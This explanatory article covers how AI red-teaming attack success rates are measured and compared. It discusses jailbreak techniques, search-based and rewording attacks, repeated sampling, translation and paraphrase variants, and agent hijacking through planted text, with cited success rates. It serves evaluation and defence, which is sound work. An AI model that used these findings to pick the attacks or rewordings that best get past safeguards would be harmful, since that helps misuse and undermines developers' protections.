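# Variation across prompts, testers and deployments in AI red-teaming results

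## What does an AI red-teaming result measure?

AI red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer or users would not want. The techniques come largely from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker against its own side's defences. The target is usually a language model, a program that responds to text with text. The unwanted behaviour may be help with a crime, a leak of private data or, if the model can operate other software, a harmful action. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of the practice as structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It also reports that the field has no consensus on the scope of red teaming or on how to assess it.

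Red-teaming results often reach the public as a single percentage. In September 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. A jailbreak is text that a tester devises to get past a model's refusals. The 94% figure might have been different with other requests, another jailbreaking technique or another way of counting responses.

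### From a request to a rate

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that anyone can download and run. One of the tests concerned hacking and started from thirty *requests*. A request is the harmful thing a tester asks for, however it is worded. CAISI gave all thirty a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many security questions are as useful to defenders as to attackers.

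Each request then needs a *wording*, the specific text used to make it. CAISI sent the requests plainly, and again with a jailbreak. For each model, it used the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks. The *tester* is the person or attacking model that writes the attacks. Here, the testers were CAISI's staff and whoever published the jailbreaks.

An *attempt* is one response from the system to one request. A system can refuse a request on one attempt and answer the identical request on the next, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Testers can often switch the randomness off, but Messing points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) that this only hides the model's uncertainty, since several continuations remain likely and the tester sees just one. The *request-level success probability*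 is the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds.

The last element is the *judge*, the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. CAISI used models as judges and counted the responses they scored "fully compliant". It also measured how much detail relevant to the request each response contained, since a model can agree to help and then provide nothing useful. GLM-5.2 complied with a low percentage of the requests with and without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed.

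The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of requests, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successes. If each request gets one attempt, the ASR is a *one-shot rate*. If each request gets K attempts and a single success is enough for the request to count, the ASR is an *at-least-once rate*, which stays the same or rises as K grows.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a much larger exercise, with 7,826 requests against three models from the developer Anthropic. The tester was a language model without the usual refusals, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models voted that it was. With an attack method that searches through many candidate wordings, the panel confirmed 667 successes against the model Opus 4.8, or 8.52%. Franco defines the attack success rate (ASR) as confirmed successes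 divided by attempts, but each "attempt" is a whole run of the search against one request, and a run can draw many responses. The 8.52% is therefore closer to the rate of succeeding at least once in several tries than to the rate of succeeding in a single try, and a reader couldn't tell this from the percentage alone.

### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

Some red teaming aims only to find what can go wrong. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of existing practice as coverage, a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". One case is enough to show that a failure is possible. If a tester gets a usable attack plan out of a model once, the model can produce it, however unusual the request was and however many tries it took. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this an "existence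 proof". A tester with this aim should look where failures seem likely and drop approaches that aren't finding any.

Measuring how often a system fails differs from searching for its weaknesses because the measurement depends on how requests are sampled. When testers search for weaknesses, their success rate depends on where they choose to look, so it is weak evidence of how often the system fails on any wider set of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic described red teaming in 2024 as a qualitative approach that could come before automated, quantitative evaluation. Since then, many testers have started with quantitative measurement instead.

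The same data can show that models fail without supporting a comparison between them. Franco counts 1,315 confirmed harmful responses from Opus 4.8 and 1,282 from a newer model, Fable 5.1. These responses show that both models can fail in all ten of the study's harm categories. The totals are useless for comparing the models, because Opus 4.8 faced four families of attack and Fable 5.1 only two. On the two families that both faced, the counts are 902 for Opus 4.8 and 1,282 for Fable 5.1.

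### The quantity behind the rate

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, start from the statistical distinction between an *estimate* and an *estimand*. An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate. The estimand is the quantity in the world that it estimates, and this is what people want to compare. Defining the estimand requires a written *threat model*, which states who attacks, what they want, what they can do and what counts as success.

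Their formal version of a threat model has three components. There is a success criterion s, which assigns 1 to a response that really is undesirable given the request and 0 to any other. There is a distribution 𝒟 of requests, which says what attackers ask for and how often. And there are conditions 𝒞: the attackers' resources and information, and the constraints on the attack. With one attempt per request, the estimand is

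α = Pr[ s(r, q) = 1 ],

where q is a request from 𝒟 and r is the system's response to it under 𝒞. The reported number is

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(rᵢ, qᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n requests on the tester's list and J is the judge's verdict, again 1 or 0. The list takes the place of 𝒟, and the judge takes the place of s. Nobody observes s directly. For a breach of company policy, one can think of it as the verdict an expert would reach after careful reading.

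In the hacking test, J is the graders' "fully compliant" rating and the list has thirty requests. The conditions include one message per request, public jailbreaks only, and the developer's recommended settings on CAISI's own servers. The distribution is harder to identify, because thirty clearly malicious requests could represent what criminals type or what a specialist thinks a model should refuse, and these may differ. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 makes a related distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A score can describe performance on exactly those questions or on the wider population of similar ones. The uncertainty is larger in the second case because the choice of questions adds to it.

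The same responses can also be used to measure two different things. Franco's search attack succeeded in 5.02% of runs against a third model, Fable 5. That rate measures how often an attacker gets something harmful, but it includes the many runs in which Fable 5 returned nothing. When Fable 5 did return a response, the attack succeeded 9.74% of the time, which makes the model about as weak on this measure as Opus 4.8, at 10.13%.

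### When two rates can be compared

Suppose a team tries a new jailbreak and an older one on the same system and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. Those rates indisputably describe the particular attacks the team ran, but calling the new jailbreak better is a further claim. Chouldechova and colleagues, who give this example, compare it to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on standard care are alive after three years. Anyone who concludes that the new treatment is superior is generalising from the trial's patients to other patients, and is also accepting three-year survival as the right measure, which leaves out side effects and cost.

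If the researchers instead reported three-year survival under standard care but two-year survival under the new treatment, the new treatment could look better even if it did nothing, because fewer patients will have died after two years than after three. A larger trial or a test of statistical significance would not fix this, because the two numbers estimate different things. A competent medical study would not make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming comparisons regularly make a similar one. For instance, a 2023 comparison in effect allowed one attack 392 responses per request and the other only one.

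This leads to their requirement of *conceptual coherence*, which is that the estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare for the claim in question. Reports often fail to meet it when they say that a system is weaker in one area of harm than in another. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests, so those about hate speech may have been much harder than those about adult content. If the requests in both areas came from what users ask a deployed system, the comparison would show which kind of failure is more frequent in use.

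In its assessment, CAISI ran safeguard tests on American models with the developers' surrounding filters switched on, as the public would use them, and on GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone running it at home would use it. The two rates can be compared to judge which system, as normally available, gives a malicious user more help, but not to judge which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

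The other requirement is *measurement validity*, which is how well the list represents the requests in the threat model and how well the judge applies the threat model's criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that a 2024 study had used to test for banned political activity. Under the policy of OpenAI, which made two of the models in that study, complying would be a clear violation for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so the study's success rate of over 80% in that category is weak evidence of harm. A judge that errs more often on one system's responses than on another's can also make two equally safe systems look different.

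Using the same procedure on both sides of a comparison does not guarantee validity. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the test questions, the same test no longer measures the same thing. A valid comparison can also use different procedures. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs one definition but different materials in English and French. Even a valid measurement is useless if the criterion is silly, such as defining undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

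An earlier version of the paper, *Red Teaming* (2024), concluded that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version is more useful because it gives the conditions for a valid comparison. Its main weakness is probably the distribution 𝒟. Testers can estimate a distribution of ordinary misuse from logs of real use, but rare and skilled attackers leave few examples and will change their requests once they see what works. A threat model for these attackers has to assume a distribution, and the most readers can ask is that testers state it.

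### Where the variation comes from

Changing any step in the exercise may change the rate. The table lists the sources of variation for the hacking test on GLM-5.2. *Deployment context*, in the last row, means the users, language, system instructions, tools and surrounding software present when a model is in use.

| Source of variation | What it would mean in the hacking test | What a change in the rate would mostly reflect |
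|---|---|---|
| Request | Thirty other malicious requests | Real difference in risk |
| Wording | The plain text, or another of the thirty jailbreaks | Real difference in risk |
| Chance between attempts | The same text, sent a second time | Chance |
| Tester | A skilled person or an attacking model writing new attacks for GLM-5.2 | Real difference in what attackers can do |
| Instructions to the tester | Permission to continue over several messages | Real difference, under another threat model |
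| Judge | Other grading models, or graders that accept partial compliance | Measurement error, or another success criterion |
| Deployment context | Z.ai's own online service in place of CAISI's servers | Real difference in risk |

Chance is the easiest source of variation to deal with, because its effect shrinks as testers add requests and attempts. With thirty requests and one attempt at each, every success moves the rate by 3.3 percentage points, and three successes (10%) are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 27%. Picking the best of several attacks also inflates the measured rate by chance, which is easier to miss. If thirty jailbreaks each had a true success rate of 10%, and their results were independent, the best would still score about 22% on average in a test of thirty requests. CAISI guarded against this in its tests of agent hijacking, where text planted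 in an email or document diverts a model from its user's task, by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and scoring it on another.

Messing separates measurement error into noise, which averaging reduces, and the effect of design choices, such as which judge to use, which remains however many items the test has. In simulations, conventional 95% confidence intervals, which ignore those choices, contained the true value less often as the number of items grew. On 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark, differences among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), the harmful-outcome rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 46.0% with one judge model and 23.6% with another, on the same scenarios. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found shifts of up to 24.2 percentage points from rewording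 the judge's instructions alone.

A test should reveal real differences in risk, but an average can hide them. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request its testers made directly, while reworked versions of the requests succeeded 98–100% of the time. GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI removed the overtly malicious framing and gave it ten multi-step tasks that involved developing attacks on software flaws.

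In practice the three are hard to separate. One of Franco's attack families rewords each request once to make it more persuasive, with no feedback from the system. It succeeded 33 times in 7,826 against Fable 5 and 597 times in 7,826 against its successor, Fable 5.1. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the same panel judged both rounds. But Franco switched to a newer attacking model between the rounds, so both the system and the tester changed. Franco defends the direction of the difference and treats its size as uncertain. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would show how much of the gap comes from the change of attacker.

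## How can an average hide the failures that matter?

A developer who calls a system safe because its attack success rate (ASR) is low may be claiming that it rarely does harm in ordinary use, that it doesn't leave one group of users at much higher risk than the rest, that it holds out against an attacker who keeps trying, or that it never fails in a way that would be unacceptable even once. The first claim can be true while the other three are false.

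Each request has its own success probability, p, and the one-shot rate estimates the mean of p over the requests that testers chose. Each of the four claims depends on a different feature of the distribution of p.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Low average rate in ordinary use | The mean of p, with each request weighted by how often users send it |
| No user group at high risk | The mean of p within the worst-affected group |
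| Resistance to a persistent attacker | How many requests have a p far enough above zero for repeated attempts to succeed |
| No catastrophic failure | The largest values of p among requests where one success would be a catastrophe, and how many such requests arrive |

Even the first claim doesn't follow directly from a red-teaming result, because testers send harmful requests and most users don't. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and 2% of those succeeded, two requests in a million would produce a harmful response. At a billion requests a day, that would still be 2,000 harmful responses daily.

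### Two models with the same one-shot rate

Two hypothetical models each have a one-shot rate of 2%. In model A, every request succeeds 2% of the time. In model B, 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. A test that makes one attempt per request can't distinguish them, however many requests it includes.

Now allow K attempts at each request. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

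1 − (1 − p)^K.

For model A, with p = 0.02 and K = 100, this comes to about 87%. For model B, p is 1 for 2% of the requests and 0 for the others. Its at-least-once rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 100.

Putting the average of 0.02 into the formula gives 87% for both models, which is 85 percentage points too high for B. The formula holds for one request with one value of p. For a set of requests, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, apply it to each request separately and then average the results. The order matters because the formula levels off as p rises. Raising p from 0 to 0.02 adds 87 points to a request's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, and raising it from 0.02 to 1 adds only 13. For the same average, a persistent attacker therefore succeeds on far fewer requests when the probability is concentrated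 in a few of them than when it is spread thinly over many.

Models A and B are the two extremes. With a one-shot rate of 2%, the at-least-once rate for 100 attempts can be anywhere from 2% to 87%, depending on how the probabilities vary between requests. A smooth but very uneven spread, with most requests near zero and a few much higher, might give a rate in between. For example, a beta distribution (one of a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.4 and 19.6 has a mean of 2% and gives an at-least-once rate of about 52%.

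The average does belong in the formula when 100 users each send a different request, drawn at random, and each tries once. Both models then have an 87% chance of producing at least one harmful response, in B's case because the 100 requests will probably include one that always succeeds. An operator can use the 87% to estimate the risk from a stream of users, but it is not a reliable estimate of the risk from an attacker who wants one particular thing.

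If 2% is an acceptable average, both models satisfy the first claim. Model A fails the claim about persistent attackers, since anyone willing to send the same request 100 times will probably get an answer. Repeating a request to model B doesn't help, but an attacker who has one of the failing requests doesn't need to repeat it. If those requests all come from speakers of one language, that group bears the whole risk and B fails the second claim. If one of the failing requests asks for a workable plan for a biological weapon, B fails the fourth claim at the first attempt. Model A fails it too, but usually only after repeated attempts.

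The two models would also need different fixes. B's developer could find the failing requests by trying each request once, then train the model to refuse them, but A's developer has no such list.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran a 2023 experiment on two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models from the same year. They sent 100 harmful requests 49 times each under a range of settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from almost no chance of success to a slight one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, while repeated attempts magnified the effect of the small increases.

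The same effect can reverse a comparison between attacks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, on 159 harmful requests. An attack called text augmentation had a lower success rate on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks. By 15 attempts per request, text augmentation was ahead, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, against 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks on models that anyone can download.

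Estimating p for each request separately is better than using the average, but it errs in the other direction by predicting too few successes. If a request has a p of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail. The tester would then estimate p as zero and predict no successes at any K, although the request has a 99% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Using separate estimates from 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that text augmentation would succeed on 77% of requests within 1,000 attempts, which was about 15 points too low. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 12 points. Fitting one distribution to all the requests together cut it to 1.7 points.

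The chance that a single request has not yet succeeded shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole set of requests, Schaeffer and colleagues found a slower decline in jailbreaking data from 2024, because the requests that remain after many attempts are mostly those with the smallest p. One exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model on which every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed.

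The formula simplifies by assuming that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account the provider blocks after ten tries will do worse.

### Small groups and rare failures

A small group can be at high risk and have little effect on the average. If a system fails 1% of the time for 97% of its users and 30% of the time for the other 3%, its overall failure rate is 1.87%.

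Combining the groups can even hide a measured harm. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be fairer on one attribute made it less fair on others. The combined results showed no such effect. Separating the results by context showed that bias had become significantly worse in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. This was a test of social bias, not an attack, but a red team that reports only a total could miss a harmed group in the same way.

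For catastrophic failures, the main difficulty is that the test is so much smaller than the deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. Suppose that one request in 100,000 always produces a catastrophic response. A test of 1,000 random requests will miss every such request 99 times out of 100 and report a rate of 0%. A million requests in use will include about ten of them. (How many requests a test would need is a question of cost, which a later section takes up.)

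Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, propose three measures in place of a single average. *Worst-query risk* is the highest p among n requests. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that one attempt at each of the n requests gives at least one harmful response:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

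Worst-query risk and behaviour frequency distinguish models A and B, but the one-shot rate does not. Over 1,000 requests, A's worst-query risk is 2%, while B's is almost certainly 100%. With the threshold at 50%, A's behaviour frequency is zero and B's is 2%. Aggregate risk is close to 100% for both models.

Jones and colleagues report that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the largest p, and they extrapolate their forecasts from those requests. But aggregate risk can be high even when every p is small. If every request had a p of one in 100,000, a million requests would almost certainly produce at least one harmful response. So the fourth claim needs evidence about both the largest probabilities and the volume of use. It also needs a separate count of catastrophic responses, because an ordinary ASR gives a crude insult and a weapon design the same weight.

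### When the mix of requests reverses a comparison

An average can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose testers send 1,000 requests each to models X and Y, trying each request once. Some requests ask for help with fraud and the others for help with hacking.

| | Fraud | Hacking | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 9 of 900 (1.0%) | 20 of 100 (20.0%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |
| Model Y | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 90 of 600 (15.0%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

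Model Y fails less often than Model X in both categories, but its overall failure rate is three times as high. Hacking requests succeed far more often than fraud requests against either model, and they make up 60% of Y's test but 10% of X's. The overall rates mostly reflect this difference in the mix of requests.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* illustrates it with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women had the higher admission rate in both faculties, but overall 84% of the men got in and only 78% of the women, because women had applied more often to the faculty that was harder to get into. Red teamers can create the same imbalance without meaning to. If they follow up whatever seems to be working, each model gets a different mix of requests, weighted towards its weak spots.

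The repair is to give both models the same mix. Multiply each category's rate by a chosen share and add the results:

overall rate = (fraud share × fraud rate) + (hacking share × hacking rate).

With the two categories weighted equally, X's rate is 10.5% and Y's is 7.75%. With X's original mix, the rates would be 2.9% for X and 1.95% for Y. With Y's original mix, they would be 12.4% for X and 9.2% for Y. Y is safer in both categories, so its rate is lower under any common mix. The size of the gap still depends on the mix, from about one percentage point to more than three in these three cases.

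When two models do better on different kinds of request, the mix of requests also determines which has the lower overall failure rate. Imagine a model Z that fails on 0.2% of fraud requests and 30% of hacking requests. If hacking is 5% of the mix, Z's overall rate is about 1.7% and X's is just under 2%. At 10% hacking, Z's rate is about 3.2% and X's is 2.9%. Z becomes the worse of the two once hacking passes about 7.4% of the mix, and further testing of either model can't show whether hacking's share should be above or below that level. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (2023) makes the general point that the choice of weights plays a key role in a study's conclusion and can sometimes reverse it.

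Models whose strengths differ in this way seem to be common, at least in tests of ability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with nearly equal total scores. The median difference was 1.24 percentage points in total score but 4.70 within subjects. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) found that weighting test questions unequally could significantly alter comparisons between models.

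Choosing the weights therefore means deciding what the comparison is for. Weights taken from logs of real use help estimate how often each model will do harm. Equal weights for every category give a rare kind of request as much influence as a common one. A regulator may want that, but whoever makes this choice should have to state it. Weights based on severity require a judgement about how many successful frauds are as bad as one successful intrusion.

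Splitting the results isn't always right either. The counts in the table could instead come from a test in which both models face the same 1,000 requests. The first column would hold conversations that the tester abandoned after one message, and the second those that went further. Model X refused so firmly that testers gave up 900 times, while Y's softer answers kept 600 conversations going. Y still has the lower rate in each column, but that no longer suggests it is safer, because its own answers led to more of the longer conversations, where attacks succeed more often. The fair comparison is between the overall rates, 2.9% for X and 9.2% for Y.

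*Causal inference*, an article about a textbook, includes a medical example with the same structure. A drug seems to lower survival overall but to raise it among men and among women, and the separate results for each sex are the correct ones. The textbook then changes the two groups to patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment. The numbers stay the same, but the drug affects blood pressure, so we can no longer assume that splitting is right. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, warns against using statistical criteria to settle such cases. Deciding whether to split requires knowing how the groups arose. For red teaming, a reasonable rule is to split results by features that exist before the system responds, such as the topic or language of the request, and to be wary of splitting by anything the system can influence.

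### When pooling is harmless

Pooling means combining results from different groups as if they came from one. It does no harm when the claim concerns the average and the test has the same mix of requests as actual use. If hacking makes up 10% of the harmful requests that model X receives, then 2.9% is the right estimate of its average rate on such requests. If the true share is 30%, the right estimate is 6.7%, more than twice the pooled figure.

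Testers can calculate the error by subtracting each category's share in use from its share of the test, multiplying the difference by the category's rate, and adding up the results. The error is zero if the shares match or if every category has the same rate, but testers can only discover that the rates are the same by looking at the categories separately.

If two models are tested on the same mix of categories, Simpson's paradox can't occur when comparing them, even if the mix is unlike anything in real use. But the result applies only to that mix and, as model Z shows, may be a poor guide to another. Publishing the rate for each category takes almost no extra work once the test is over, and it lets readers apply their own mix.

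Even a test with a perfectly representative mix would give models A and B the same 2%, so the average still isn't good evidence for any of the other claims.

### The case for a single figure

There is still a good argument for reporting one number. A developer with forty rates has to make a single yes-or-no decision about release. If it names the figure and the threshold in advance, it can't later pick the breakdown that makes the model look best. Breakdowns also produce false alarms. A check that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable categories will flag two or three out of 50. Expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each failure by its severity and adds up the results, is a respectable single number to aim for.

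This argument supports reporting a single figure, but the figure has to match the claim. A claim about resistance to a persistent attacker needs the rate of at least one failure in K attempts, with K stated. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how failure accumulates over repeated interaction. A claim about user groups needs the failure rate in the worst-affected group, with enough data on each group that the worst isn't picked out by chance. Expected harm suits a catastrophic risk in principle, but the sum may depend almost entirely on one probability that is too small for the test to measure. A decision can also rest on several conditions that must each be met, so their results shouldn't be averaged, just as a car has to pass inspection on both its brakes and its headlights.

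In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) show that an attack's success rate can vary widely depending on how the results are summarized. They ran an attack called PAIR with 100 requests against Mistral-7B, a small, older model, in nine configurations. The success rate averaged 39.7% across the nine and reached 69% in the best one, which is the kind of figure that a paper on a new attack usually reports. But different configurations succeeded on different requests, and 88% of the requests succeeded under at least one configuration. A second attack, on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, averaged 2.7% over 36 configurations and reached 17% at best, but 43 of the 100 requests succeeded at least once.

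Maple and colleagues call a rate from a single configuration "not wrong, but incomplete". The 88% is the most relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to release a model to people who will try everything, and the 39.7% would be badly misleading. Even the 88% can only rise as testers add configurations, so it means little without a list of the ones they tried.

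## How much do results vary between harmful requests and between wordings?

One attempt may succeed where another fails because the tester asked for a different harm, worded the same request differently, or got a different result from the same prompt by chance. A tester who sends each request once, in one wording, can't tell these causes apart. Doing so takes several requests, several wordings of each, and several attempts at each wording, and few studies include all three.

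### Requests and repeated attempts

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which tested each of its models on 200 requests with eight attempts at each, uses a standard statistical result to split the uncertainty in a measured rate. For n randomly chosen requests, each in one wording and with K attempts,

variance of the measured rate = (1/n) × [ Var(p) + (mean of p(1 − p)) / K ].

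The first term in the brackets is the variance of the success probability, p, between requests. The second is the variance due to chance between attempts, and only this term shrinks as K grows.

Suppose a test of 100 requests has an average success rate of 20%. With one attempt at each request, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the rate) is four percentage points, however much the chance of success varies between requests. If every request has a 20% chance of success, making 49 attempts at each cuts the standard error to about 0.6 points. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the standard error stays at four points no matter how many attempts the tester makes.

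The Llama 2 experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how a model can shift from one of these patterns towards the other. The average barely changed with temperature, while repeated attempts succeeded on more and more requests. The researchers used 49 combinations of decoding settings, which govern how a model picks each word. They collected about 240,000 responses per model, enough to estimate p separately for each of the 100 requests and plot the estimates as a histogram. They also tried two temperatures higher than any in the 2023 study they were repeating.

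With the randomness switched off, a request should succeed either every time or never, so an average of 20% means that about 20 of the 100 requests always succeed. At higher temperatures, the estimated success probabilities spread out. Chouldechova and colleagues measured this spread by its entropy, which is low when the estimates cluster at a few values and high when they cover many, and found that it rose greatly with temperature. For a given average, the variance between requests is largest when every request's success probability is 0 or 1, so it falls as the estimates move away from those extremes. More of the total variation then comes from chance differences between attempts, but the average doesn't show this change.

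The result partly contradicts the 2023 study, which concluded that some decoding settings made models more vulnerable. The flat average comes from the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). On the 7-billion version, the one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran a similar test on four newer open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each of 876 requests 20 times in the same wording, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across all 20 attempts, 18–28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The share was lower across the five attempts at a single temperature, at 5–12% for temperature 0 and 13–24% for temperature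 1.

These figures overstate how often a model switches between safe and unsafe responses, because a change from refusal to partial compliance counts as a change of label. When Larsen treated partial compliance as refusal, the average share fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some of the remaining changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the responses inconsistently for nine of those requests.

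For most requests, one attempt was a good guide to the usual outcome. On Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single attempt matched the majority of all 20 labels about 92.5% of the time. Larsen also found that labels were less stable on requests with higher compliance rates, and concluded that models "waver" on borderline requests. That may be true, but the variance of a yes/no label is p(1 − p), where p is the compliance rate, and it rises with p up to 50%. One would therefore expect much the same correlation from arithmetic alone.

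Llama 2 dates from 2023, and all of Larsen's models are small. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides some evidence on current commercial models. As a first step in a study of persuasion, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts, most of which looked risky but were harmless, to six models at their default settings, including Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then sent each refused prompt four more times, except those in the most harmful group.

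This second round covered about 4,500 combinations of model and prompt. In at least 399 (9%), the model refused some of the new attempts and not others. The true share with mixed outcomes is probably higher, because a model that only occasionally answers a prompt will usually refuse it all four times. But Jordan left out the most harmful group, so the 9% may be a poor guide to how these models treat overtly dangerous requests.

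### Different wordings of one request

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the study that best separates the effect of wording from chance. It tested 370 harmful requests from public collections in five wordings each: the original English, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. Five models received the same texts at temperature zero. A model from a company that had made none of the five judged the responses, and its verdicts agreed closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 responses.

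The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful response, according to the judge of Zhou and colleagues.

| Model | Original wording | Lowest and highest of the four rewordings | At least one of the five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3–13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3–7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8–15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5–14.3% | 27.8% |
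| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8–20.0% | 25.1% |

No rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each of four rewordings with the original on five models. Of the 20 comparisons, six showed significant differences after correcting for the number of tests, and five of those were decreases in the success rate. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, all four rewordings had a lower success rate than the original, yet 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one rewording. Each rewording made some requests succeed but made a larger number fail.

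Five attempts will usually produce more failures than one, even if the wording makes no difference. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of each request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The text of the responses varied (98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed), but the judge's verdict didn't change for any of the 370 requests. So on these two models, the changes in wording caused the new failures, which affected 9.2% and 6.2% of requests. They did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the largest effect.

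In the published results for GPT-4o-mini, an average of 8.8% of requests succeeded in any given wording, and 16.8% succeeded in at least one of the five wordings. Requests that succeeded at all therefore did so in an average of 2.6 wordings. These rates imply that differences between requests account for roughly 50–80% of the variance in outcomes and wording for the rest, depending on how the successes were spread among those requests. At temperature zero, random variation between attempts adds almost nothing.

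The request seems to matter at least as much as the wording, though the wording still matters a lot. Across the five models, 12–28% of requests succeeded in at least one wording. If success in one wording had been independent of success in another, the range would have been 26–58%. The observed range is lower because some requests tend to succeed however the tester words them.

Messing proposes a variance model with separate terms for test items, wordings and the interaction between them. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the interaction is important, because the wording that works depends on the request. A tester therefore can't rely on the single most dangerous wording for every request. On average, testing one wording identified 53% of the requests that succeeded in at least one of the five wordings, and testing three identified 85%. Those percentages would probably be lower if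 the full set had more than five wordings. Three of the four rewordings also came from the same machine-translation system, so they may be more alike than the wordings real attackers would choose.

Larsen found that 5–12% of requests changed label at temperature zero, whereas Zhou and colleagues found no changes in their repeated test. Part of the difference is probably due to the labels, since Larsen used three and Zhou and colleagues used two. Larsen's judge also ran with its randomness on. Hardware can introduce small differences too, even when a model always picks the most likely word. Public services often run at higher temperatures, where chance would add to the effect of wording.

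### When rewording changes the request

Rewording a request shows the effect of wording only if the new version still asks for the same thing. In Messing's model, every variant must keep the same task, inserted content and answer format. Zhou and colleagues had their judge check whether each rewording preserved the original intent. The judge found that 92–94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language texts did, but only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had become milder and more abstract. Excluding the rewordings that changed the intent lowered the at-least-once rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changes of meaning explain little of the result.

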